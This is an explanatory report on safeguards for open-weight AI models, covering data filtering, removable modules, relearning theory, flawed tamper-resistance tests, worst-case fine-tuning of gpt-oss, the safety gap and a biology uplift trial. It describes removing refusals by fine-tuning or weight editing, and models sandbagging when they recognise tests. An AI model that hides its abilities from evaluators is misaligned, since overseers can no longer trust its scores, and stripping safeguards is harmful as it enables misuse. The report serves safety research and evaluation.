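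Circuit breaking did help here, because it made the models worse at using hazardous text in the prompt. Combining it with filtering protected against several kinds of attack better than either did alone. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with putting the abstract in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information by searching may not gain much from the model. The safeguard still failed, but this limit on uplift may make the failure less important.

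The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, hoping to slow relearning further. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even wrong text about biology familiarised the models with the subject enough to help them guess.

These results all come from small models whose knowledge of the subject was modest even without filtering. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model had reached about 50% on WMDP, and none of the models had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For knowledge of this kind, the experiment is good evidence against the claim that every safeguard in the weights is easy to undo, but much weaker evidence about what filtering would do for a model near the frontier.

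### Where filtering may not work

Casper and colleagues cite a less encouraging result from a larger model, a worst-case study of OpenAI's gpt-oss in which one implementation of filtering was ineffective. They add that developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how much computing they used to remove it, so it is hard to tell whether the method failed or only this implementation of it.

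From the studies available, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a narrow scientific topic. A model that has read the rest of the field may be able to infer much of what is missing. They leave open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

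Filtering also does little against tendencies such as writing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests. Models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to provoke than models that had seen such text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove a technical fact because it is precise and appears in few documents. Rudeness needs no precise knowledge, and a model may have to recognise it to avoid it.

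Computer security is hard to filter for a different reason. A programmer who can find flaws to repair them can usually find flaws to exploit, and much of the skill comes from ordinary code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score fell modestly after Moonshot's filtering and related measures, about as one would expect if most of the ability comes from material the company wanted to keep.

### Modules that a developer can withhold

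Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including the vaccine researchers who have a legitimate use for virology. A developer that wanted a full model for trusted customers and a filtered one for the public would have to train both. Roland and colleagues, from AE Studio and Anthropic, propose a way to get both from a single training run. They add a small block of weights, a module, for each sensitive subject, so that the output of a layer becomes

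output = shared(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module is on and every update changes it, while the shared weights change only some of the time. Much of what is special to virology therefore ends up in that module. Before publishing the weights, the developer can delete the module and keep the complete model on its own servers.

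The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. After removing a module, the researchers measured how well the model still predicted text on that subject by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in training. A score of 0.6 means that it did as well as the ordinary model 60% of the way through training, and a score of 1 means that nothing was lost. Removing a module gave scores close to those of models trained separately on filtered data, and fine-tuning restored less of the lost ability than it did after unlearning.

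The modules did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training text by subject. The removed abilities scored 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with modules. A filter lets unlabelled virology text through, and the whole model learns from it. In the modular model, the virology module has already specialised, so it seems to absorb most of the knowledge from that text. This could matter in practice, because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

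Neither score is near zero. The authors' explanation is that a small model's skill at predicting a virology paper is mostly general skill with English, which can be learned from any text. As models grow, more of their improvement comes from virology itself. In tests from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the abilities removed by filtering or by deleting a module did fall further behind as the models grew, and they became harder to restore. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

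The attack in these tests was very weak. It used about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues say that a larger attack would probably restore part of the ability, as it would in a filtered model. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they measured only how well the models predicted text, not what the models could do. They also accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a harmful ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

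Anthropic mentioned this research in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, while arguing that testing should decide the matter. Anthropic helped carry out the research, so this is not an independent endorsement. Ordinary filtering is simpler for a developer that wants only a public version. Modules are mainly useful to a developer that also wants to keep the full version, and that developer would have to protect the deleted part from theft.

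### Whether missing information guarantees slow relearning

The hope behind both filtering and unlearning is that if the information isn't in the weights, an attacker has to put it back, which should take a long time. Rosati and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. They measure information as mutual information, which for harmful data D and released weights W is

I(D; W) = H(D) − H(D | W)

H(D) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the data before anyone looks at the weights, and H(D | W) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a developer chooses the harmful data independently of everything else and then leaves it all out of training, the weights contain no information about it, so the mutual information is zero.

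The theorem concerns any guarantee that a model whose weights hold I bits of harmful information will take at least B(I) updates to relearn the task. If the guarantee depends only on I and covers every possible model, B(I) can be no more than one, even when I is zero.

A model whose output carries no information about the right answer can still learn to give it in a single update. Suppose a model has one weight a and outputs a·x, where x is either +1 or −1 and the right answer is x itself. The developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always zero. The loss is ½(a − 1)², its slope at a = 0 is −1, and one update with a step size of 1 moves a to 1, where every answer is right. Relearning is this quick because the input already contained what the task needed. Similarly, a model trained on general biology may need only a little training in a hazardous branch of it.

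Another of their examples shows that recovery time can change while the information stays the same. The model has one weight w, which starts at 0, and it outputs w for every input. Its loss on a training example with the right answer y is ½(w − y)². It trains on 20 examples with a step size of 0.5, so each update moves w halfway to that example's answer. Nineteen of the examples are harmless and have the answer 0, and one is harmful and has the answer +1 or −1 with equal probability.

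If the harmful example comes last, w stays at 0 until then and finishes at 0.5y. If it comes first, w moves to 0.5y and each of the 19 harmless examples halves it, leaving 0.5²⁰y, or about 0.00000095y. In both cases w has the same sign as y, so anyone who can read w exactly can tell what y was, and the weight holds one full bit of information about the harmful example.

Now someone retrains the model on the harmful example with a step of 0.1. Each update removes a tenth of the distance between w and y, which multiplies the loss by 0.9², or 0.81. If the ability counts as restored at a loss of 0.005, the number of updates n is the smallest whole number for which

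starting loss × 0.81ⁿ ≤ 0.005

| Harmful example | Released weight | Information about y | Starting loss | Updates to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came last | 0.5y | 1 bit | 0.125 | 16 |
| Came first | about 0.00000095y | 1 bit | about 0.5 | 22 |
| Left out | 0 | 0 bits | 0.5 | 22 |

The last row applies the same formula to a filtered model. Leaving the harmful example out removes the bit of information but makes relearning no slower than putting that example first. The difference between 16 and 22 comes entirely from how far the loss has to fall, since every update shrinks it by the same factor. In larger models, the speed of relearning can differ as well. Rosati and colleagues also tested the effect of order on a language model with 160 million parameters. They kept the amount of training on the target task fixed but varied when it occurred in the run, and relearning tended to be faster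 when that training came later.

These examples are deliberately simple, and the theorem covers every possible model, including ones no developer would release. It shows that a developer cannot argue only that a model lacks the information, but must also establish something about how the model behaves under further training. It does not show that filtered language models relearn quickly.

In an experiment on the Deep Ignorance models, Rosati and colleagues changed the form of the weights without changing the models' outputs. They found that the filtered model's advantage in resisting fine-tuning could disappear or even reverse. If this is right, part of the advantage O'Brien and colleagues measured came from how the weights happened to be arranged rather than from the model never having read the filtered material.

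The experiment was much smaller than the one it challenges, with three runs of 293 updates for each comparison. The unfiltered model had a small lead on questions kept out of the training, but three runs are too few to tell whether that lead is real. The paper's introduction suggests that filtering may add little or no resistance, but its discussion limits the conclusion to certification and includes the caveat that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack. The code was due for release only on publication, so the result is hard to check before then.

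O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. *DETER* (2026), which came out the following month, still describes filtering as substantially more durable than unlearning. It proposes filtering the data and also suppressing whatever the model learns about the blocked subject during pretraining. At every model size tested, this combination was more than twice as resistant to fine-tuning as either filtering or unlearning alone. If the finding holds up, developers can do more than filter. But it also rests on fine-tuning tests, and a change in the form of the weights might affect those results too.

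### Why tests of durability mislead

The dispute over Deep Ignorance resembles an earlier one, in which Qi and colleagues re-examined two defences, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise, whose lead author, Domenic Rosati, later led the work on missing information, pushes a model's representations of harmful text towards random noise. The RepNoise paper had reported that a treated model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used only the kinds of attack that each team had said its defence could resist, and often ran the team's own code.

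Qi and colleagues first tested how much the results depended on chance. The original test of RepNoise presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. With some settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. They did the same with three attacks on TAR. The original paper had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP score to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before any unlearning.

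Averaging an attack's results over several runs understates the risk, because an attacker can try again after a failure and needs to succeed only once. If an attack works in 30% of runs, the chance that at least one of five runs works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A defence that stops most runs may therefore give very little protection, and a single failed attack is poor evidence that the defence works.

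The same attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the original teams' training code with a standard public library, while keeping the data and main settings the same. Small changes to the settings made attacks that had sometimes failed work consistently. The people who design a defence usually also write the attacks used to test it, and they have less reason than an outsider to keep improving an attack that fails.

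Even the format of the questions can change a model's score. The first public version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP when the testers used the benchmark's standard format. When they put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored more than 45%. The weights had not changed, so the model already had knowledge that the standard test missed. TAR's developers had meanwhile found and corrected a fault in their training data, and the version they then released no longer showed the jump. That corrected version is the one that gave garbled answers about microbiology.

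Fine-tuning is also only one way to tamper with a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that people who run a model on their own machines can alter its prompts or its internal representations with much less effort than retraining it. A defence that slows fine-tuning may do nothing against these methods. If recovery time is defined only for fine-tuning attacks, a long recovery time does not show that the model resists them.

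Testing is still useful, but it supports only limited claims. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover an hour-long attempt or the use of explosives. A claim that a model resists tampering could likewise state which modifications the testers tried, how much data they used, and how many times they repeated each attempt.

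## How to measure the worst a released model could do

The third premise of the case for restriction is that a model's weights hold dangerous capability, or that someone can add it. A test of the model as shipped can confirm this premise but can't refute it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on long-answer questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score roughly 20%. The released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, but a copy the researchers had fine-tuned scored higher than the experts.

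### Why the released model's score is only a minimum

A model's "capability" can mean three things. The first is what the released model does for a user with its refusals in place. The second is what it does once it no longer refuses. The third is what it does when someone has also trained it on the dangerous subject, given it tools such as a web browser or a terminal, and let it try many times.

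A worst-case evaluation aims at the last of these. If w is the released weights and M is the set of all the changes an adversary could make to the model and the tools around it, then

worst case(w) = max over m in M of score(m(w))

The worst case is at least as high as the score after any change in M that the testers try. M includes making no change, so this also holds for the score as released. Better elicitation can raise the estimate but can't prove that the testers have found the maximum. They can't try every prompt even on an unchanged model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

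The changes in M include fine-tuning, but Tse and colleagues also list steering a model's internal states, deleting or compressing some of its weights, merging it with another model, and training a second model on its output. A model that passed every test can therefore have descendants that would fail, and according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), no mechanism exists for testing those descendants before people use them.

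### The safety gap

The safety gap is capability with safeguards gone minus capability as released. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, introduced the term along with software for measuring it. Ideally they would have asked each model realistic dangerous questions and compared its replies with expert answers. They know of no such set of questions, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they used a substitute:

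effective dangerous capability = accuracy on related harmless questions × share of harmful requests the model complies with

For biology, the accuracy comes from WMDP, the multiple-choice test used in much of the research on tamper resistance. The software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even from a model that would otherwise refuse. The compliance rate comes from 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons. One language model wrote the questions and another judged the replies.

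The researchers measured five Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards. They did this by fine-tuning the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and, separately, by editing the weights directly, as people do to make the "abliterated" copies on Hugging Face. They could not edit the largest model this way.

Accuracy rose from around 55% for the smallest model to approximately 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance changed enormously. The released models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Suppose that compliance went from 5% to 95% at both ends of the range. The safety gap would then be

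smallest model: 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.50

largest model: 0.85 × (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.77

Actual compliance varied between models and methods, so these figures only illustrate why the gap grows. The larger model has more knowledge that a test misses when the model refuses to answer. As released, all the models scored below 0.05 on effective dangerous capability except the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often even with its safeguards in place. Testing only the released versions would therefore have given little sign that the larger models could do more harm.

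The measure is crude because a model may answer harmless questions about a subject better than dangerous ones, which would make the product too high. Guessing can also raise WMDP scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46%, so the smallest model's 55% may reflect very little knowledge. Real ability may therefore rise more steeply with size than these scores do. The same pattern appeared in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, but two model families are not enough to show that it holds generally.

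Removing safeguards can also make a model worse at other things. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly had almost no such effect. A tester who used only fine-tuning might therefore underestimate how useful an altered model would be.

A small safety gap doesn't mean that a model is safe. A model with little dangerous knowledge has almost no gap, but so does a very capable model that never refuses a request. The gap measures how much dangerous capability a test of the model as released misses. The decision to release depends on the higher of the two scores, one measured with the safeguards in place and the other with them removed.

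### What tampering finds that prompts miss

Che and colleagues compared the two ways of looking for hidden ability. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then tried to recover it with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering. The table gives WMDP scores for the unmodified model and for four of the methods, including ELM. Random guessing would score 25%.

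| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering brought back nearly all the knowledge that circuit breaking was meant to remove, although a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that it was almost gone. Across the methods, fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps. TAR was the most resistant, but its output was often not fluent, much as Qi and colleagues found in their own tests.

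Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so it may have added new knowledge as well as uncovering knowledge the models already had. The first row of the table suggests that it added little, because the best tampering attack raised the unmodified model's score by only one point. This distinction doesn't affect the third premise, since a person who wants the capability doesn't care whether the model already had it.

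Tampering tests may also be useful for closed models. In this experiment, fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack did, and models that were more vulnerable to one tended to be more vulnerable to the other. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might achieve. These results come from versions of one fairly small model, tested on one subject.

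There is still no standard way to test for the worst a released model could do. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many attacks and defences in one toolkit, and measures both how harmful a model becomes after tampering and how useful it remains. Casper and colleagues argue that no toolkit yet covers the full range of changes people can make to a model. Researchers also disagree on whether to measure the effort of an attack in tokens, training steps, compute or human work, so their results are hard to compare.

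### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at the company needed to know what a determined attacker could turn the model into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions behind the work: whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

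"High" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get otherwise in creating known biological threats. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues left it out because gpt-oss was far from High in that area and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

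OpenAI's researchers imagined an adversary who had strong machine-learning skills, could collect specialist data, and had at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They took the adversary's role themselves, using the company's own reinforcement-learning system. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general capability. They also trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

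**Biology.** The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The researchers used a version without refusals to approximate what someone could get by jailbreaking it. On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on unwritten laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests, on which the two models did about equally well on average. The claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3 is therefore better supported by OpenAI's tests than by these.

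Among open-weight models, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but often not by much. It did about as well as Kimi K2 on unwritten laboratory knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 at finding errors in protocols. It clearly led on a new test that used procedures experts had carried out themselves and that were not available online. On the SecureBio tests it beat R1-0528 with a browser by about 3 to 5 points. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models for harm, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution for a decision about release.

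The hacking tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 of these challenges and held back the professional-level ones for testing. Its score on the professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. The researchers also tested the models on simulated networks that required a series of linked steps, and no model completed any of these without hints.

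The extra training may have helped so little because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising ideas too early, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in skills of this kind. The researchers tried several other techniques, none of which added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

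OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to publish. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases that each add a little could together reach a dangerous level.

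The conclusion depends heavily on where "High" begins. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the study's methods under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve what it published. It noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in protocols, so the conclusion relied heavily on that one result. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in advance, but not what they were or how it chose them. In July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had begun treating another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The study's comparison model, o3, may therefore have been fairly close to the High threshold.

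METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight. METR found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all the urgent ones, which included training on data closer to ProtocolQA and distinguishing refusals from real inability. This makes the study more credible, but METR considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

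### Whether other adversaries would fail too

Wallace and colleagues showed that one capable team, with particular data and tools, did not get gpt-oss to the High capability level in mid-2025. Whether other people will also fail depends on how they differ from that team.

Most criminals could not afford to spend a million dollars or more on retraining a released model, but a government or a large company could. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and publishes the new weights. Others could then start from a much stronger model without spending anything on training. OpenAI's study did not cover that possibility.

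Few attackers would match OpenAI's researchers at reinforcement learning, so in that respect the study probably overstates the danger. But some attackers may know more about the dangerous subject. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was small and incomplete. For example, it included many cryptography puzzles but no real software flaws still unknown to the software's makers. A group with a private collection of such flaws, or with unpublished laboratory records, might produce a more dangerous model.

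An attacker might also train gpt-oss on the text OpenAI left out of pretraining. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues didn't try restoring the removed documents, but they say this might raise the model's ability. However, o4-mini, a closed model trained without the same cut in biology text, did no better than gpt-oss on biology relative to its general ability. They take this as a sign that more biology text may not bring an attacker quick gains.

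The study used basic tools, mainly a browser and a terminal. Other researchers have got better hacking results with systems that keep track of progress and divide a task among several agents. Such systems can improve for years while the weights stay the same. New uses that a score on a set of puzzles would not have predicted can also turn up after release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes work from October 2026 in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who had not yet received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

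Methods of training and prompting will also improve. In the formula for the worst case, the set M grows as people invent new methods, so the maximum can rise but never fall. Because the developer can't patch copies already downloaded, a worst-case estimate made before release needs a date and some allowance for later progress.

That allowance can be small for some models. If extensive training has already brought out most of what a model can do, a little more training will add little. Wallace and colleagues explain their cybersecurity results this way. But Casper and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised models well above their advertised abilities. The gpt-oss study is good evidence of what attackers with similar resources and methods could do soon after the model's release, but much weaker evidence of what a government could do, or what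 anyone could do with methods that didn't exist in 2025.

### What developers report

Few developers publish tests of this kind. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the main open-weight developers in 2025. They found that Meta said it had evaluated its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba had published a short safety evaluation of Qwen 2.5 covering subjects such as fraud and privacy, apparently without trying to remove the safeguards. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release.

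Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues made a more systematic count for the research organisation RAND in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026). They proposed evaluation practices proportionate to the particular risks of downloadable weights, then checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met criteria PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them. Casper also co-wrote this paper, so the two assessments are not fully independent. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes worst-case testing of open-weight models as uncommon, and adds that it is still unclear how to do it rigorously.

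The clearest example from 2026 is Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released along with a smaller version. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. The company says the copies provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models, but it gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the comparison was.

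Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes testing models trained to stop refusing. It doesn't mention training them to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. On that description, the study measured what the models could do without safeguards, but not how much more they could do with further training. The company also commissioned tests from four outside organisations, and it acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

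Moonshot's hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro is not a worst-case result. RAND's count ends in April 2026, so it doesn't cover Kimi K3, which came out in July and which UK and US government evaluators tested jointly. Some developers may also run worst-case tests without publishing the results, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. Wallace and colleagues addressed that concern by describing their training only in outline and withholding the fine-tuned weights.

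Testing only the released model can also give developers the wrong incentive. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer could then do well on the tests by adding superficial safeguards. Superficial refusals would lower the published score as much as a real lack of knowledge would, and they are much easier to produce.

### Models that recognise a test

All these estimates assume that a model tries as hard in a test as it would for a real user. A model that can tell it is being tested might not. It might refuse more often, or give worse answers than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on a multiple-choice test, but recognises 40% of them as test questions and guesses on those, with a one-in-four chance of being right. Its score would be

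0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 25% = 46%

The tester sees 46% and cannot tell from the score alone that the model could have got 60%. And if one model recognises tests more often than another, part of the difference between their scores is unrelated to ability.

A model trained not to refuse may still hide what it can do, because it can comply with every request and deliberately answer badly. Further training may help more, since rewarding right answers discourages the model from holding back. But if the score stays flat, as it nearly did in OpenAI's hacking tests, the model may have reached its limit or the training may have failed to bring out what it was hiding. Failures such as clumsy tool use and poor time management look more like real weakness than concealment, although a model could fake those too.

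Researchers can check an elicitation method on "password-locked" models, which they have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. They know the ability is there, so they can see whether the method finds it. Success on such a model is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the method would work on a model that learned on its own to recognise tests.

Thinking Machines had the evaluation company Apollo Research test Inkling for awareness of being evaluated. Thinking Machines reports only that its outside testers, as a group, found no meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models. It doesn't report how often Inkling recognised a test or how its answers changed when it did, so nobody outside the company can correct Inkling's other scores for those changes.

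## Whether AI models help people cause serious harm

The fourth premise of the case for restriction is that a model's dangerous capability helps real people do serious harm. The evidence for this varies with the task and the person. In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI models from mid-2025 did not make novices more likely to finish the main sequence of work. Models helped novices much more with biological problems solved at a computer. Anthropic believes its Mythos 5 model could help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. In computer security, a model can carry out much of an attack itself, but tests of that ability leave out much of what a criminal has to do.

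### Measuring uplift

As a formula, the uplift that a model gives someone on a harmful task is

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

To measure whether an AI model helps people cause serious harm, researchers need to compare similar people attempting the same task with and without the model. They usually assign people to the two groups at random, so that any large difference in results probably comes from the model. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so researchers use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

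Benchmarks test a model's answers without anyone having to act on them, so they don't measure how much the model helps a person cause harm. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, with twelve other open-weight models. On 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, all thirteen models beat the experts' reference score of 31%, and Beam scored highest at 61%. Reflection still judged that Beam would have only a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons. The company cautions that its biology tests do not measure success in a laboratory or how much a model improves a user's work there.

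An answer can sound helpful without providing uplift, because it may contain a mistake that a beginner can't spot or repeat what the person would have found with a search engine. Even real uplift on a task may not lead to harm, because the task is usually only one part of a longer project.

### Why help with one step may change little

A harmful project is a chain of steps, and a person who fails at any of them fails altogether. If pₖ is the chance of completing step k after completing the ones before it, then

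P(whole project succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An AI model's help matters most at the step that is most likely to stop a person from causing harm. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of making a workable plan, a 30% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 20% chance of hurting people with the result. The chance of doing all four is 0.24%. A model that guarantees a workable plan raises it to 0.30%, while a model that doubles the chance of success in the laboratory raises it to 0.48%.

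The amount of harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. A very small uplift could matter if a single success would kill thousands of people, while a large uplift could matter little if hardly anyone wants to try.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives one estimate of how uplift in a laboratory might translate into harm. Its forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful. This is informed opinion about a hypothetical result, but it shows that the forecasters did not expect harm to rise in proportion to laboratory success.

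### The laboratory trial

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This result did not show whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do (METR, 2026). The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial to find out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial and its results. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From late June to late August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA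 and producing the virus. The other two tested basic measuring skills.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial was more like using a downloaded model without filters than using an ordinary closed service. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

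Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
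| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The study's main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks. The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points, a difference of one person. If one more person in the AI group had finished, its completion rate would have almost matched the internet group's, and with three more it would have been nearly 1.4 times as high.

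### What the trial rules out

The completion rate in the group with AI models was 0.79 times the internet group's 6.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval corresponds to completion rates with AI models of about 1.6% to about 17%. The result is therefore consistent with AI models greatly reducing the number of novices who finish, making no difference, or more than doubling that number.

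So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The researchers had chosen its size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this one would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. It would have detected a tripling about three-quarters of the time.

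The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

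The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report. It also depends on assumptions about how similar the tasks are. The upper limit is the most useful part, because it suggests that a fivefold or tenfold gain on a typical task is unlikely for these models and users. The lower limit is below 1, so there may have been no benefit.

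There were other signs of a small benefit. People with AI completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and they were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, all except the final step of assembling DNA. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive but not statistically significant trend. People who got further in the eight-week trial might have finished with more time, but it ended too soon to tell.

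The difference in the cell-growing task was statistically significant among regular attenders. But people were randomly assigned before anyone knew who would attend regularly, so the regular attenders in the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to AI. The comparison that includes everyone is more reliable, and it narrowly missed significance.

### Why good answers did not become good results

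The models often gave wrong advice on assembling DNA. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, saying that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have noticed the mistakes and asked a better question, but the participants often knew too little to do so.

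Text is also a poor way to teach some manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, the people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while the people without it became more convinced it would have helped. This is a good reason not to measure uplift by asking people whether they expect a model to help.

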